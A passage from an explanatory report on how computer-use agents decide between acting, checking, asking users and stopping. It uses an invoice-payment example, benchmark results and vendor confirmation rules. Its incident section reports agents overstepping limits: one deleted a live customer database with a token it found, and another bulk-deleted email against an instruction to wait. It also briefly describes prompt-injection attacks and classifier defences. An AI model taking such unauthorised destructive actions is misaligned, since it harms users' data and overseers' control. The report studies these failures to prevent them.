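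The world-side share includes 1,751 steps in which the agent needed to check a calculation, so it doesn't measure only missing facts. These agents also work through text and named tools instead of a screen, so the share could be quite different for a computer-use agent. Still, an agent that could only ask the user would often consult the wrong source.

#### Splitting the uncertainty

PROUR has a model propose five readings of what the user wants. For each one, the model proposes possible next actions, and PROUR then computes how likely the model is to take each action under each reading. As with PACE's click scores, let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities. Let pₖ be the action probabilities under reading k, and p̄ their average over all K readings. Then

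world-side uncertainty = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

user-side uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ).

The world-side measure is the doubt that remains once a reading is assumed. The user-side measure is the extra doubt that arises when different readings lead to different actions, so it is zero if they all lead to the same one. Li and colleagues call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but use the terms only to label whether the answer lies in the world or with the user.

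Suppose "March" means the month of issue in three of the five readings and the month payment is due in the other two. Each reading identifies one invoice with certainty. The average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the total entropy is about 0.67, all of it user-side. If instead all five readings identify the same invoice, but under each one the model gives equal probability to using the saved card and not using it, the entropy is 0.69, all of it world-side.

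PROUR then applies its tests in a fixed order:

1. If user-side uncertainty exceeds 0.25, clarify.
2. Otherwise, if world-side uncertainty exceeds 0.20, verify.
3. Otherwise, act.

PROUR puts questions to the user first because what the agent needs to look up may depend on what the user wants. That order makes sense when each reading of the request requires a different search. In the Northwind task, though, scrolling through the invoices helps under either reading and is less burdensome than a question, so the agent should scroll before asking.

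#### Training the questions

Choosing a source doesn't produce a good question, so Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write the queries for both the user and the software. It earns a reward for making the right answer easier to predict:

R = ℓ(Y | history, query, response) − ℓ(Y | history).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, in the target Y. Y is the user's true goal when the agent consults the user, and the next action in a reference solution when it consults the software. The reward is positive when a query brings useful information, negative when it brings misleading information, and zero when the agent makes no query. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7 during training, which means that by the end a typical response roughly doubled the probability of each token in the target.

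The simulated user revealed details only in reply to precise, relevant questions, so vague questions could bring the model little reward. The reward doesn't penalize asking, so PROUR relies on its thresholds to limit the number of questions.

#### Results

The table shows success rates on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, using Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
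|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| Clarify only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Verify only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Model chooses the source when prompted | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Using both sources helped most in the shop tasks, where verification alone did slightly worse than the plain agent. In the airline tasks, verification alone did as well as PROUR. PROUR also improved stronger agents, raising success from 25.2% to 40.3% with Qwen3-32B and from 37.1% to 48.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark that adds telecom tasks, PROUR averaged 29.0%, compared with 17.0% for the agent alone and 27.2% for the best earlier method.

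Part of the gain came from training the model that writes the queries. When an untrained Qwen3-1.7B wrote them, PROUR averaged only 22.5%. Estimating uncertainty takes 30 model calls per decision, but limiting the estimates to 16 per task cut the average time from 697 to 559 seconds without lowering success.

PROUR has no option to stop. If the user doesn't know the answer and the software doesn't contain it, the agent can only keep inquiring or act. Its thresholds also don't account for the stakes. A choice between two actions with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy just under 0.20, so PROUR would act, whether that meant saving a draft or making an irreversible payment. With the costs in the Northwind example, paying without asking requires a probability of 0.98. A developer could use PROUR's split to choose between looking and asking, and the cost-based thresholds to decide whether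 either is worthwhile and when to stop.

### When the probability is wrong

The thresholds work only if the estimate of p is accurate, and models estimate it poorly. As with the click scores, a model can be very confident about a wrong choice. In Derner's household test, Gemma 4 without reasoning classified 199 instructions as clear in all ten attempts and was wrong about 38 of them. Even when all ten attempts agreed that an instruction was clear, the model was right only about 81% of the time, far below the 98% needed to pay the invoice.

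The same score can also mean different things in different settings. On the new robot tasks, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" classifications were right. But a version of the method that relied on the votes alone asked about all 42, because it had learned from the household data to treat such votes as unreliable. PROUR's thresholds also had to change with the model. When GLM-4-32B replaced Qwen3-8B as both the agent and the uncertainty estimator, recalibrating the thresholds raised success from 33.3% to 37.0%.

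A developer can fix this by measuring how often the agent was right in similar past cases and using that frequency as p. This takes a lot of data when the stakes are high. To be 95% confident that the agent is right more than 98% of the time, a developer needs about 149 similar cases with no errors, and few developers will have that many for an unusual payment.

Without such data, the agent should lean towards asking, because paying when it should have asked can lose much more than asking unnecessarily. If the agent believes p is 0.99 but it is really 0.85, paying is worth −5 and asking is worth 8, so the agent loses 13 by paying. It never loses more than 2 by asking an unnecessary question. Looking up the fact is better still, because it often removes the need to estimate its probability.

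Like click confidence, PROUR's measures can miss a gap. If all five readings take "March" as the month of issue, the user-side uncertainty is zero, so the agent won't ask which month the user meant. It therefore still needs its list of preconditions.

### When the loss is hard to price

L can be harder to estimate than p. Ninety minutes may account for the time needed to recover a wrong payment, but it doesn't account for a damaged relationship with a supplier. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) point out that a long answer wastes time, whereas breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and they see "no obvious common currency" for comparing the two.

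People nevertheless take both uncertainty and cost into account. In the first of two experiments, 125 participants chose how to respond to questions, such as when a customer asks which drinks a bar has. When the list of options was long, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure of the customer's taste. When the list was short, they more often listed everything, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

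In the second experiment, 120 people read instructions, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet, and rated how likely they were to act or to ask a clarifying question. Adding a second possible cabinet, or a similar ambiguity, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. Adding a third possibility made almost no further difference. Making the consequences of a mistake worse raised the rating by about 4 points.

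These results broadly fit a threshold. With two equally likely cabinets p is 0.5, and with three it is one third, so both cases may already be well below the point at which asking becomes worthwhile. Tsvilodub and colleagues model the answers in the first experiment with *expected regret*, the amount a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Here, the expected regret of paying is (1 − p)(G + L), which the agent compares with the cost of a question. The study describes what people tend to do, though, so a developer can't use it to work out how much a wrong payment would lose.

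An exact price is often unnecessary. The inequality can be turned round so that the agent acts without asking only if

L < c/(1 − p) − G.

With p = 0.95, c = 2 and G = 10, the limit is 30 minutes. To decide whether the agent may pay without asking, someone only has to judge whether a wrong payment would be worse for the user than losing 30 minutes. For most payments the answer will be obvious, even if nobody can say whether the harm is equivalent to losing 90 minutes or 900.

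A developer can also try several values for a cost and see whether the agent's decisions change. When Derner varied the cost of executing an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, CATWAY's average cost on the new robot tasks stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. If a decision changes within the plausible range, the organisation using the agent should set the value rather than the model, as LookOut's users could.

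### When the action needs permission

Some actions need approval even if the agent is certain what the user wants. Adding a large penalty to L for acting without permission wouldn't enforce this, because (1 − p)L is zero when the agent is sure it has the right invoice. A large enough G would still outweigh a penalty charged on every unauthorised action.

Tang and colleagues instead remove unauthorised actions from the options before comparing values. Their agent keeps its beliefs about the user separate from a record of permissions, which lists what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified approval, change or withdrawal can alter that record, so a long run of approved Northwind payments doesn't authorise the next one.

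They also exclude any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed limit, even if its expected value is positive. For example, an operator might forbid any action with more than a 0.1% chance of emptying the company's account. Applying this limit requires another probability estimate, which has the same calibration problem as p. The permission record doesn't have this problem, because a program can check whether the approval exists.

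Under this restriction, if the Northwind payment needs approval and the user doesn't reply, the agent has to stop without paying, whatever the value of p. It can still ask for approval, and one approval can cover several actions. For example, the user might allow the agent to pay Northwind invoices of up to €500 until the end of June. Within those limits the agent can pay without asking for approval each time, but if p is too low, it still has to ask which invoice the user means.

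## Asking the user

The agent scrolls through the accounts page and opens the card's details. These show that two Northwind invoices could be "the March invoice" and that the saved card belongs to the company. They don't show which invoice the user means, and the agent may need approval before it pays.

An *information question* asks for something only the user can supply, such as which invoice they meant. A *permission question* asks them to authorise a particular action, such as paying €4,200 now. The agent can ask for information as soon as it notices that something is missing, but it can't sensibly ask for permission until it knows exactly what it would do. If the user doesn't reply about the invoice, the agent can still prepare a draft payment for the likelier one, because the user can delete the draft, but it can't pay without permission.

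### Writing a useful question

Suppose the invoice of 3 March is for €4,200, the one of 24 February is for €3,850, and the company card ends in 0417.

| | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Which invoice do you want?" | "Two unpaid Northwind invoices could be the March one: €4,200, issued 3 March and due 2 April, or €3,850, issued 24 February and due 26 March. Which do you mean? I'll fill in the form and check with you before paying." |
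| Permission | "Shall I click Pay?" | "Pay Northwind €4,200 for the invoice of 3 March, using the company card ending in 0417? You can't reverse this payment. Choose Pay, Change or Cancel. If you cancel, I'll leave the invoice unpaid." |

A good question tells the user what information is missing, what the agent has found, what the choices are and what will happen next, so the user can answer without opening the accounts page. "Which card?" would be a bad question however it was worded, because the agent can find the answer on the card's details page.

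Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, a benchmark for phone agents, count four kinds of question as faults:

- asking for something the user has already said
- asking about a detail the user has no wishes about, which the agent should decide itself
- asking the user to choose without showing the options
- asking about a low-level step, such as "Should I click the confirm button?"

The agent should apply the last rule carefully when the button makes a payment. The user has to approve the payment, but "Shall I click Pay?" gives them nothing to judge it by. The question should describe what the click will do.

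The agent can sometimes ask for information and permission in one message. It could offer three buttons, "Pay €4,200 for the 3 March invoice", "Pay €3,850 for the 24 February invoice" and "Pay neither", and state above them which card it will use. With the values used earlier, where the right payment is worth 10 minutes and each question takes 2, asking once instead of twice raises the expected value from 6 minutes to 8. This works only if the user picks one of the complete options. If they type "the March one", the agent learns nothing about the invoice and has no clear approval.

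### VeriOS: training an agent to ask

In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an interface agent to ask when going ahead would be risky. They distinguish four "untrustworthy scenarios". Two arise in the software: an *environmental anomaly*, such as a pop-up or a lost connection, and a *sensitive action*, such as pressing a control that shares the user's location. The other two come from the user's request: *missing information*, and *multiple choices*, where several options would fit.

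At each step, the agent classifies the screen as normal or as one of these four. If the screen is normal, it acts. Otherwise it must send the user a question through a special ask action. The agent then looks at the same screenshot again, together with its question and the user's answer, and chooses what to do. It is not allowed to ask again at that step.

This rule stops the agent from questioning the user endlessly, but it is too strict for payments. If the agent asks for permission to pay and the user replies "Which invoice is that?", the agent has an answer but no permission, and the rule forces it to choose an action anyway. A safer version would allow one follow-up question before a commit action and have the agent stop if it still lacks permission.

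Training has three stages. First, the researchers split each example into two parts. One part contains the instruction and the screenshot, and is used to teach the model to classify the situation and write a question. The other adds the question and its answer, and is used to teach the model to choose the right action. In the second stage, the model learns from both parts by imitation. In the third, the researchers refine its behaviour using reinforcement learning, with rewards for recognising the situation and for acting correctly.

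The order of the training examples greatly affected the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. After the second stage, it chose the right action for 57.2% of test screenshots if it had been trained on the two halves of each example one after the other. Shuffling all the halves lowered this to 41.2%, and teaching one skill completely before the other lowered it to 30.5%.

Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites for testing and training. The table shows how often three models chose the right action on the test screenshots. The first column shows the model that VeriOS-Agent-32B started from, and the second shows the strongest of the 13 existing models in the comparison.

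| Situation | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VeriOS-Agent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental anomaly | 36.4% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 77.8% | 77.8% | 94.1% |
| Missing information | 14.3% | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Multiple choices | 9.5% | 16.7% | 47.6% |
| Normal | 61.0% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| All screenshots | 45.5% | 54.0% | 70.4% |

Wu and colleagues report an overall result of 73.8% for VeriOS-Agent-32B, which is the unweighted average of its results in the five situations. For the existing models, they instead weight every screenshot equally. By that method, VeriOS-Agent-32B gets about 70.4%, still 16 percentage points above the best existing model.

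The agent improved most where the user had left something out, and did about as well as the larger model on normal screens. It did worst on multiple choices, the situation closest to the two Northwind invoices, where it still got more than half of the steps wrong. The sample is also small. The published percentages fit a test set of 187 screenshots, only 14 of which have missing information. Each screenshot tests one step, so the results don't show how often the agent would finish a whole task or how many questions it would ask.

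Agents still had difficulty recognising when to ask. Existing models classified the situation correctly in 46.5% to 61.0% of cases. After the second stage, the 7-billion-parameter VeriOS agent did so in 80.2% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter one in 74.9%.

### ColorAgent: checking the user's history first

*ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that uses the VeriOS method when it knows nothing about the user. When it has a record of the user's past behaviour, it uses that instead. For example, if someone asks for a hamburger, the agent can check which kind they usually order and add that to the request.

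ColorAgent scored 69.0% on the VeriOS screenshots, the same as VeriOS-Agent-32B before reinforcement learning. On MobileIAR, a benchmark in which the right action depends on the particular user, it scored 58.7% using that user's history. That was better than the other methods tested, but far from reliable enough for an agent to guess instead of asking before a payment, especially since a mistake with an invoice is much harder to correct than one with a burger order.

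### Success with vague instructions

AmbiBench measures how much agents lose when an instruction becomes less clear. Its 240 tasks use 25 phone apps, and the instructions come at four levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Detailed | Lists the menus and buttons to use when ordering a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Standard | Gives the same order without the steps |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" |
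| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" |

At the last two levels, the agent can question a simulated user, a language model that has the full list of requirements. The unstated requirements deliberately differ from the app's defaults to keep agents from succeeding by luck. For example, the user wants Coke Zero when the app selects ordinary Coke by default.

AutoGLM, an agent that can't ask the user questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Fairy, which can ask, was worse at following detailed instructions. With GPT-4o as its planner, it carried out 66.7% of the key steps, compared with AutoGLM's 81.3%. But it completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions and scored higher than AutoGLM across the whole benchmark, 40.4% to 35.4%.

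Sun and colleagues then reran the tasks that Fairy had completed despite incomplete instructions, this time without letting it ask questions, and it failed all of them. This is good evidence that its questions had mattered, though the size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They reran only successes, some of which might have failed on a second run anyway, and they had made sure the default answers were wrong. Defaults are often right in everyday use, so an agent that can't ask would fail less often there.

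Giving an agent the option to ask is also not enough. UI-TARS-7B, another agent that could ask, completed only 21.7% of tasks overall. On average, Fairy obtained 17.7% of the missing requirements through its questions, UI-TARS-7B 12.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B 2.4%. Most of their questions were acceptable, but they asked too few. These agents used GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash or small open models. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may ask more readily.

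AmbiBench tests only information questions. When the instruction is complete, the simulated user answers every question by telling the agent to decide for itself. An agent that asked for approval before paying for a fully specified order would get that reply, and training for a high score could produce an agent that never asks permission.

### How long an answer stays useful

An agent can ask the right question too late, after it has built much of its work on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer is worth at different points in a task. They used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something the agent needed:

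- the *goal*, or what it should produce
- an *input*, such as which data to use
- a *constraint*, such as a rule or a limit
- *context*, meaning background knowledge about the field

The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. Instead, the researchers sent it in a message that began like an afterthought from the user. The message arrived after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing part.

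The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas tests short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real programs.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
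| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the MCP-Atlas tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it 30% of the way through reduced success to 50%. Supplying a missing input became less useful more gradually as it was delayed. Supplying missing constraints made no difference in MCP-Atlas, but agents rarely succeeded at those tasks even with full instructions. Too few tasks had missing context to measure its effect well. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better without the context (75%) than with it (67%), probably by chance.

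Gulati and colleagues' results don't support, as a general rule, their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through was better than none for all three kinds of information in the table. In MCP-Atlas, late answers about the goal made almost no difference, and only late answers about inputs left agents noticeably worse off. Each row of the table is based on 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

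In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, the timing of the answer had little effect on success. Even with full instructions, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time, so they were mostly failing for other reasons. But the share of their work that a fully informed agent would not have needed rose from zero when the answer arrived at 10% to 21.7% when it arrived at 90%.

The researchers explain the decline with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of the answer at time t, and let C(t) be the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If the agent can't undo those actions, then

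V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

In the Northwind task, scrolling through the list and opening the card's details don't depend on which invoice the user means, so C stays at zero and the answer keeps its full value. The agent can look first and then ask a better question. Filling in the payment form and clicking Pay do depend on the invoice. The formula counts these two actions equally, although the agent can clear a form in seconds and can't take back a payment. A developer who uses the formula should give more weight to actions that are hard to undo. The agent must ask before it clicks Pay, however early or late in the task that is.

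Models that decided for themselves when to ask did not time their questions well. In 300 further sessions in the simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are late for a question about the goal but acceptable for one about an input.

Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, although GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra questions did harm. All three models are about a year old, and the agents worked largely through tools and code, so these figures may not apply to a current agent that works from screenshots.

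### Confirmation rules in current products

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all provide for users to approve risky actions, but they divide responsibility for this differently. Anthropic builds rules into its own browser agent, Claude in Chrome. OpenAI and Google also publish guidance for developers, who have to show the approval prompts and enforce the users' answers in their own programs.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

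- In *Manual*, the newer version of the side panel asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. The older version has the user approve a plan first, listing the websites and the approach. Claude then works within the plan but still checks before sensitive steps.
- In *Auto*, the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews each action for safety and blocks those it judges unsafe. It then looks for another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking before every step.
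- In *Skip*, it doesn't pause for approval, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. The guide doesn't explain how this fits with Skip mode, which it describes as never pausing to ask. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, Claude also asks before opening financial sites.

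Claude in Chrome isn't allowed to make purchases or other financial transactions, or to delete anything permanently, even with the user's approval. It could therefore find both Northwind invoices and ask which one the user meant, but the user would have to make the payment. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents doesn't rule out financial transactions, but suggests having a human confirm them.

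OpenAI tells developers to let the user make decisions that are hard to undo, such as buying something, destroying data or sending information elsewhere. Entering sensitive details in a form already counts as sending them. Some pages save or send text as it is typed, so an agent that waits until the final Submit button to ask could be too late. OpenAI also warns that text on the screen can't grant permission. If Northwind's invoice includes the words "approved for immediate payment", the agent still needs the user's approval.

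The same guide offers a sample booking program that fills in a reservation, asks for approval before submitting it, and then checks the saved result. The user can watch the browser, take control, hand control back or stop the run. Taking control is useful for steps the agent shouldn't perform, such as entering a password. When the user hands control back, the agent's last screenshot is out of date, so it should take a new one and recheck anything the user might have changed.

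Information questions need support from the program too. In a companion guide, OpenAI tells developers to pass any clarifying question from the model to the user before continuing. This step is easy to overlook because, in the usual loop, a plain-text reply with no tool call means that the model has finished, and a clarifying question has the same form. If the program prints the text and ends the run, the user has no way to answer.

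Google says a separate safety system can mark each action its model proposes as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked. If an action needs confirmation, the developer's program must ask the user before carrying it out. Google gives accepting a cookie banner as an example, so even minor actions can need confirmation. Google advises against using the tool at all for tasks with critical decisions, sensitive data, or serious errors that nobody could correct. The Northwind payment would probably be one of these tasks.

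### When users approve without reading

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if they read it. A user who has just approved thirty harmless clicks may approve the next by habit, even if it pays the wrong invoice. The agent's record would then show that the user authorised the payment, which could make the mistake harder to dispute than if the agent had never asked.

Approval rates are weak evidence of whether users read the agent's requests. Suppose a share e of the requests are wrong, and the user reads a share r of them, rejects every wrong one they read and approves the rest. The user then approves 1 − er of all requests. If 5% of requests are wrong, a user who reads everything approves 95%, one who reads half approves 97.5%, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. A high rate could mean that users have stopped reading or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, a developer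 can plant some wrong requests in a trial with harmless data, for example with an altered amount, and count how many users reject them.

Interruptions also take time and attention. Gulati and colleagues cite two studies of people at work. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured what it takes to recover from a badly timed one. Frequent prompts can also defeat the purpose of delegating. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* listed confirmation before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an early browser agent. Futurism objected that a user who has to keep checking the agent can't leave it to work.

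Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces that the agent can now act without approval for each step, because a classifier checks whether the action is safe and matches the user's request. Anthropic's evidence concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email. In its current test, such attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with no extra safeguards, and never when the classifier and a check for suspicious content were both running.

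These results support automatic approval as a defence against attackers, but they don't show how well it catches honest mistakes. The agent would still have to ask which Northwind invoice to pay, because paying either one would match the request to "pay the March invoice", and a classifier that compares the action with the request would have no reason to block the wrong one.

#### Asking less often

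An agent can interrupt the user less often by batching its questions. If it needs to know which invoice to pay and what reference to put on the payment, it should ask both in one message. But it shouldn't delay a question about the goal until others arise, since the answer may have lost most of its value by then. A sensible time to ask a batch of questions is after the agent has taken a first look around and before it begins work that depends on the answers.

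Asking for permission only at commit actions removes many more prompts. An agent that asked before every action would have interrupted the user seven times while it looked into the Northwind payment, and none of those prompts could have prevented a loss. The user has more reason to read a single prompt before the payment. This only works if the agent recognises a commit action before taking it. If it can't tell from the page or its documentation whether a button labelled "Next" would place an order, it should treat the click as a commit action and ask.

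Users can also decide in advance what needs approval. In *HumanAgencyBench*, a test of chat assistants, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) generally treat asking for crucial missing information as good behaviour. But they acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer a useful first attempt to a question. Such a user might let an agent save drafts based on its best guess and want to be asked only before it sends something.

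Product permissions are often broader than this. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes how the user grants access one app at a time and can choose "Always allow". Claude in Chrome has a similar option for websites, and Anthropic warns that the agent may then take unintended actions anywhere on the site. On an accounts page, a user may be willing to let the agent read every invoice but want to approve each payment over €500. A limited approval, like the earlier one for Northwind invoices, can express that. If the user instead chose "Always allow" in January so that the agent could look up one invoice, that permission will still be in force in June unless they remove it.

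## Stopping, and what incidents show about agents that did not

If the user never says which Northwind invoice they meant, the agent has to stop. Four situations call for this.

| Reason to stop | In the Northwind task | What would let the agent continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't find a fact it needs | The payment history doesn't show whether the first click on Pay went through | Confirmation from the bank or from Northwind |
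| Nobody can answer in time | The user is on a long flight and the agent's session is about to end | A reply naming the invoice |
| The agent lacks permission | The user has chosen an invoice but hasn't approved the payment | Approval of that payment |
| The task is impossible | Northwind has no unpaid invoices | A new instruction |

A late reply is a reason to stop only when waiting has become useless. Until then, the agent can keep a draft and work on something else. It also needn't abandon the whole task. If the user had also asked for a list of last year's Northwind payments, the agent could finish the list and stop only the payment.

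Before declaring a task impossible, the agent should distinguish a task that can't be done from one it failed to do. A missing button may be in a menu the agent never opened. If the agent reports its own failure as proof that the task is impossible, the user may give up on something they could have done themselves in a minute.

Stopping can also do harm. The thresholds for acting came from comparing each outcome with handing the task back, so a deadline changes them. Suppose the invoice the user means is due today, and paying it late would be as bad as losing 30 minutes. The gain G from paying the right invoice rises from 10 to 40, while the loss L from paying the wrong one stays at 90, because the right invoice is paid late whether the agent stops or makes that mistake. The probability above which acting beats stopping, L/(G + L), falls from 0.90 to 0.69. A deadline therefore makes a guess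 more attractive, but an agent without permission should still stop and put the deadline where the user will notice it.

### Handing the task back

The agent should leave the software in a state that will do no harm if it is left unattended for a day. A filled-in payment form on a shared computer isn't safe, since anyone who sits down could click Pay. The agent should save the form as a draft or clear it. It should also cancel anything it has scheduled to run later.

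Bang and colleagues found that agents often fail to restore an earlier state, so undoing earlier changes is risky. An agent should reverse a change only if it knows how and can check the result. Otherwise, it should list the change and leave it in place.

A good message for the Northwind task might read:

> I haven't paid Northwind. Two unpaid invoices could be the March one: €3,850, due 26 March, or €4,200, due 2 April. I asked you at 10:15 which one you meant and haven't had a reply. I saved a draft payment for the €4,200 invoice and changed nothing else. Which invoice should I pay? I'll ask for your approval before paying it.

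The agent's message opens with what did not happen, so that a user who reads only the first line doesn't think the invoice is paid. If the agent had clicked Pay but couldn't confirm the result, the first line should say so. "The payment failed" would be a guess, and the user might pay again because of it.

The program that runs the agent also needs to record whether the agent finished or gave up. A plain-text reply normally ends the run in either case, so a scheduler that counts every ended run as a success would mark the invoice as paid even if the agent had given up. A developer can prevent this by making the agent end each run with an explicit status, such as finished, stopped or uncertain.

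### The order of steps that nobody can undo

Sometimes an agent stops too late to prevent harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to move their Friday flight to Thursday. The agent cancels the Friday ticket, searches for a replacement and finds that every Thursday flight is full. It can now stop and report what happened, but the user has no flight. If the agent had searched before cancelling, it would have found that Thursday was full while the Friday ticket was still valid.

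Searching first doesn't eliminate the risk, because the last seat may sell while the agent is cancelling. The order of the steps determines what the user is left with if something goes wrong halfway.

| Order of steps | If the agent has to stop halfway |
|---|---|
| Cancel, search, book | The user has no flight |
| Search, cancel, book | The user has no flight if the seat has sold |
| Search, book, cancel | The user has two tickets and may not get a refund for one |
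| Change the booking in a single step, if the airline allows it | The user normally keeps the original flight |

Let r be the chance that the booking fails after the agent has cancelled, and T the loss from having no flight. Let s be the chance that the cancellation fails after the agent has booked, and F the price of the spare ticket. Booking first is better when

sF < rT.

If r and s are both 5%, and a missed trip would cost the user €1,000 and a spare ticket €200, the expected loss is €10 for booking first and €50 for cancelling first. If the spare ticket cost more than the missed trip, cancelling first would be better. The agent should read the refund terms before taking either step and ask the user to approve both together, since a user who approves only the cancellation has not agreed to buy anything.

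In general, an agent should look things up first, then take the steps it can reverse, then the ones it can't. Software can help by delaying the irreversible effect of a click. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the rule at Railway, which hosts software and databases, as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway's dashboard collects changes into a batch that the user can review before any of them takes effect, and it holds deleted data for 48 hours. Railway published this account after an agent had deleted a customer's live database by a route that had neither protection.

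### Five incidents

For each incident below, it helps to establish what the agent couldn't see, what it assumed, which check would have exposed the mistake and which barrier could have blocked the action. The evidence varies a good deal, and only one case clearly involves an agent working through a screen.

| Incident | How the agent worked | Main evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Commands | The agent's own explanation; Railway confirms the deletion |
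| OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026 | Commands | The user's explanation and screenshots |
| Operator's eggs, February 2025 | Screen | The user's reconstruction; OpenAI admitted a failure |
| The 72 eggs, November 2026 | Unclear | The agent's own explanation |
| Anthropic's tests, reported October 2026 | Web forms in some cases, a page-fetching tool in another | The developer's investigation |

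An agent's explanation of an action is weak evidence of why it acted. When someone asks for its reasons afterwards, the model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and that answer may have little to do with what caused the action.

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for routine work in a staging environment, a copy of a system kept for testing. The agent ran into a login credential that didn't match. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete command to the cloud host Railway. The volume held the live customer data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

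Nothing in front of the agent showed whether the live system used the same volume or how much the token allowed. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know himself that it could delete data. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and added "I didn't verify."

The agent could have looked up which environments used the volume, read the warning in Railway's documentation that the command permanently deletes a volume and everything on it, or asked Crane, who had not requested any deletion. Railway's dashboard would have kept the volume for 48 hours after a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately without requiring confirmation.

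Crane wrote that Railway's command-line tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds of token existed, but conceded that the company's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

Crane, the founder, believed the recent backups were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so hidden state misled Crane as well. Railway recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

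#### OpenClaw and the inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting messages in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a description of her screenshots, which show the agent's commands, including a comment about a "nuclear option" for old mail.

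Yue believes *compaction* caused the failure. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the program replaces the older parts with a summary, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, the agent lacked user-side information that it once had. It then proceeded as though it had permission. It could have reread the original request from a saved log before deleting in bulk. An email connection that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented the damage, and so would a permission record stored outside the conversation, like the one Tang and colleagues propose.

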